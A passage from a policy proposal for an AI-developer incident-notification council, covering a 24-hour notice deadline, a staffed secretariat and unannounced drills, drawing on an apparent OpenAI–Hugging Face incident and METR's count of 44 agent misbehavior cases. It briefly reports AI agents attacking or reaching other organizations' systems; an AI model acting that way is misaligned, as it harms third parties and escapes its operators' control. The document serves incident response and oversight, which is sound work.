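| Deadline | A short notice to the victim and the government within 24 hours of the suspicion, with an update after 72 hours | OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia |
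| Secretariat | A duty officer at all hours, independent staff, and a log of every notice | The companies' accounts of their first contact differ |
| Drills | An unannounced weekend call every three months and a yearly exercise with executives and officials | The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday |

For the government counterpart, the federal cybersecurity agency is a natural choice because ANCHOR-CI already runs through it.

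The 24-hour deadline is strict, and some early notices will be wrong, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that this is manageable. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company published an incomplete account on July 16, expanded it on July 27 and corrected it on July 30. A first notice only has to describe what the company suspects, when it happened and whom to call. With this deadline, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by August 13, four weeks earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the breach.

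To encourage members to meet the deadline, the council could publish each year how long each member takes, on average, to give notice after it suspects an incident. This would at least embarrass the slowest. The averages would leave out incidents a company never detected, so members should also agree to monitor every test in which an agent could reach another organization's systems.

The secretariat could be small. Having someone awake and on duty for all 168 hours of the week requires at least five full-time staff, and perhaps a few more to run the drills and keep the contact list current. The secretariat shouldn't investigate the causes of serious incidents. METR, which has documented 44 cases of misbehavior by major developers' agents, wants independent researchers to lead or review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause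 investigations*. The researchers could take dates from the council's log. Mission Local reported that the researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to study how well OpenAI responded, so council members would have to promise in advance to share evidence of their own responses.

At least one drill a year should begin with a victim who doesn't know whose model caused the incident. The developers would have to search their own records under time pressure, and the one whose model was involved would have to tell its rivals and the government.
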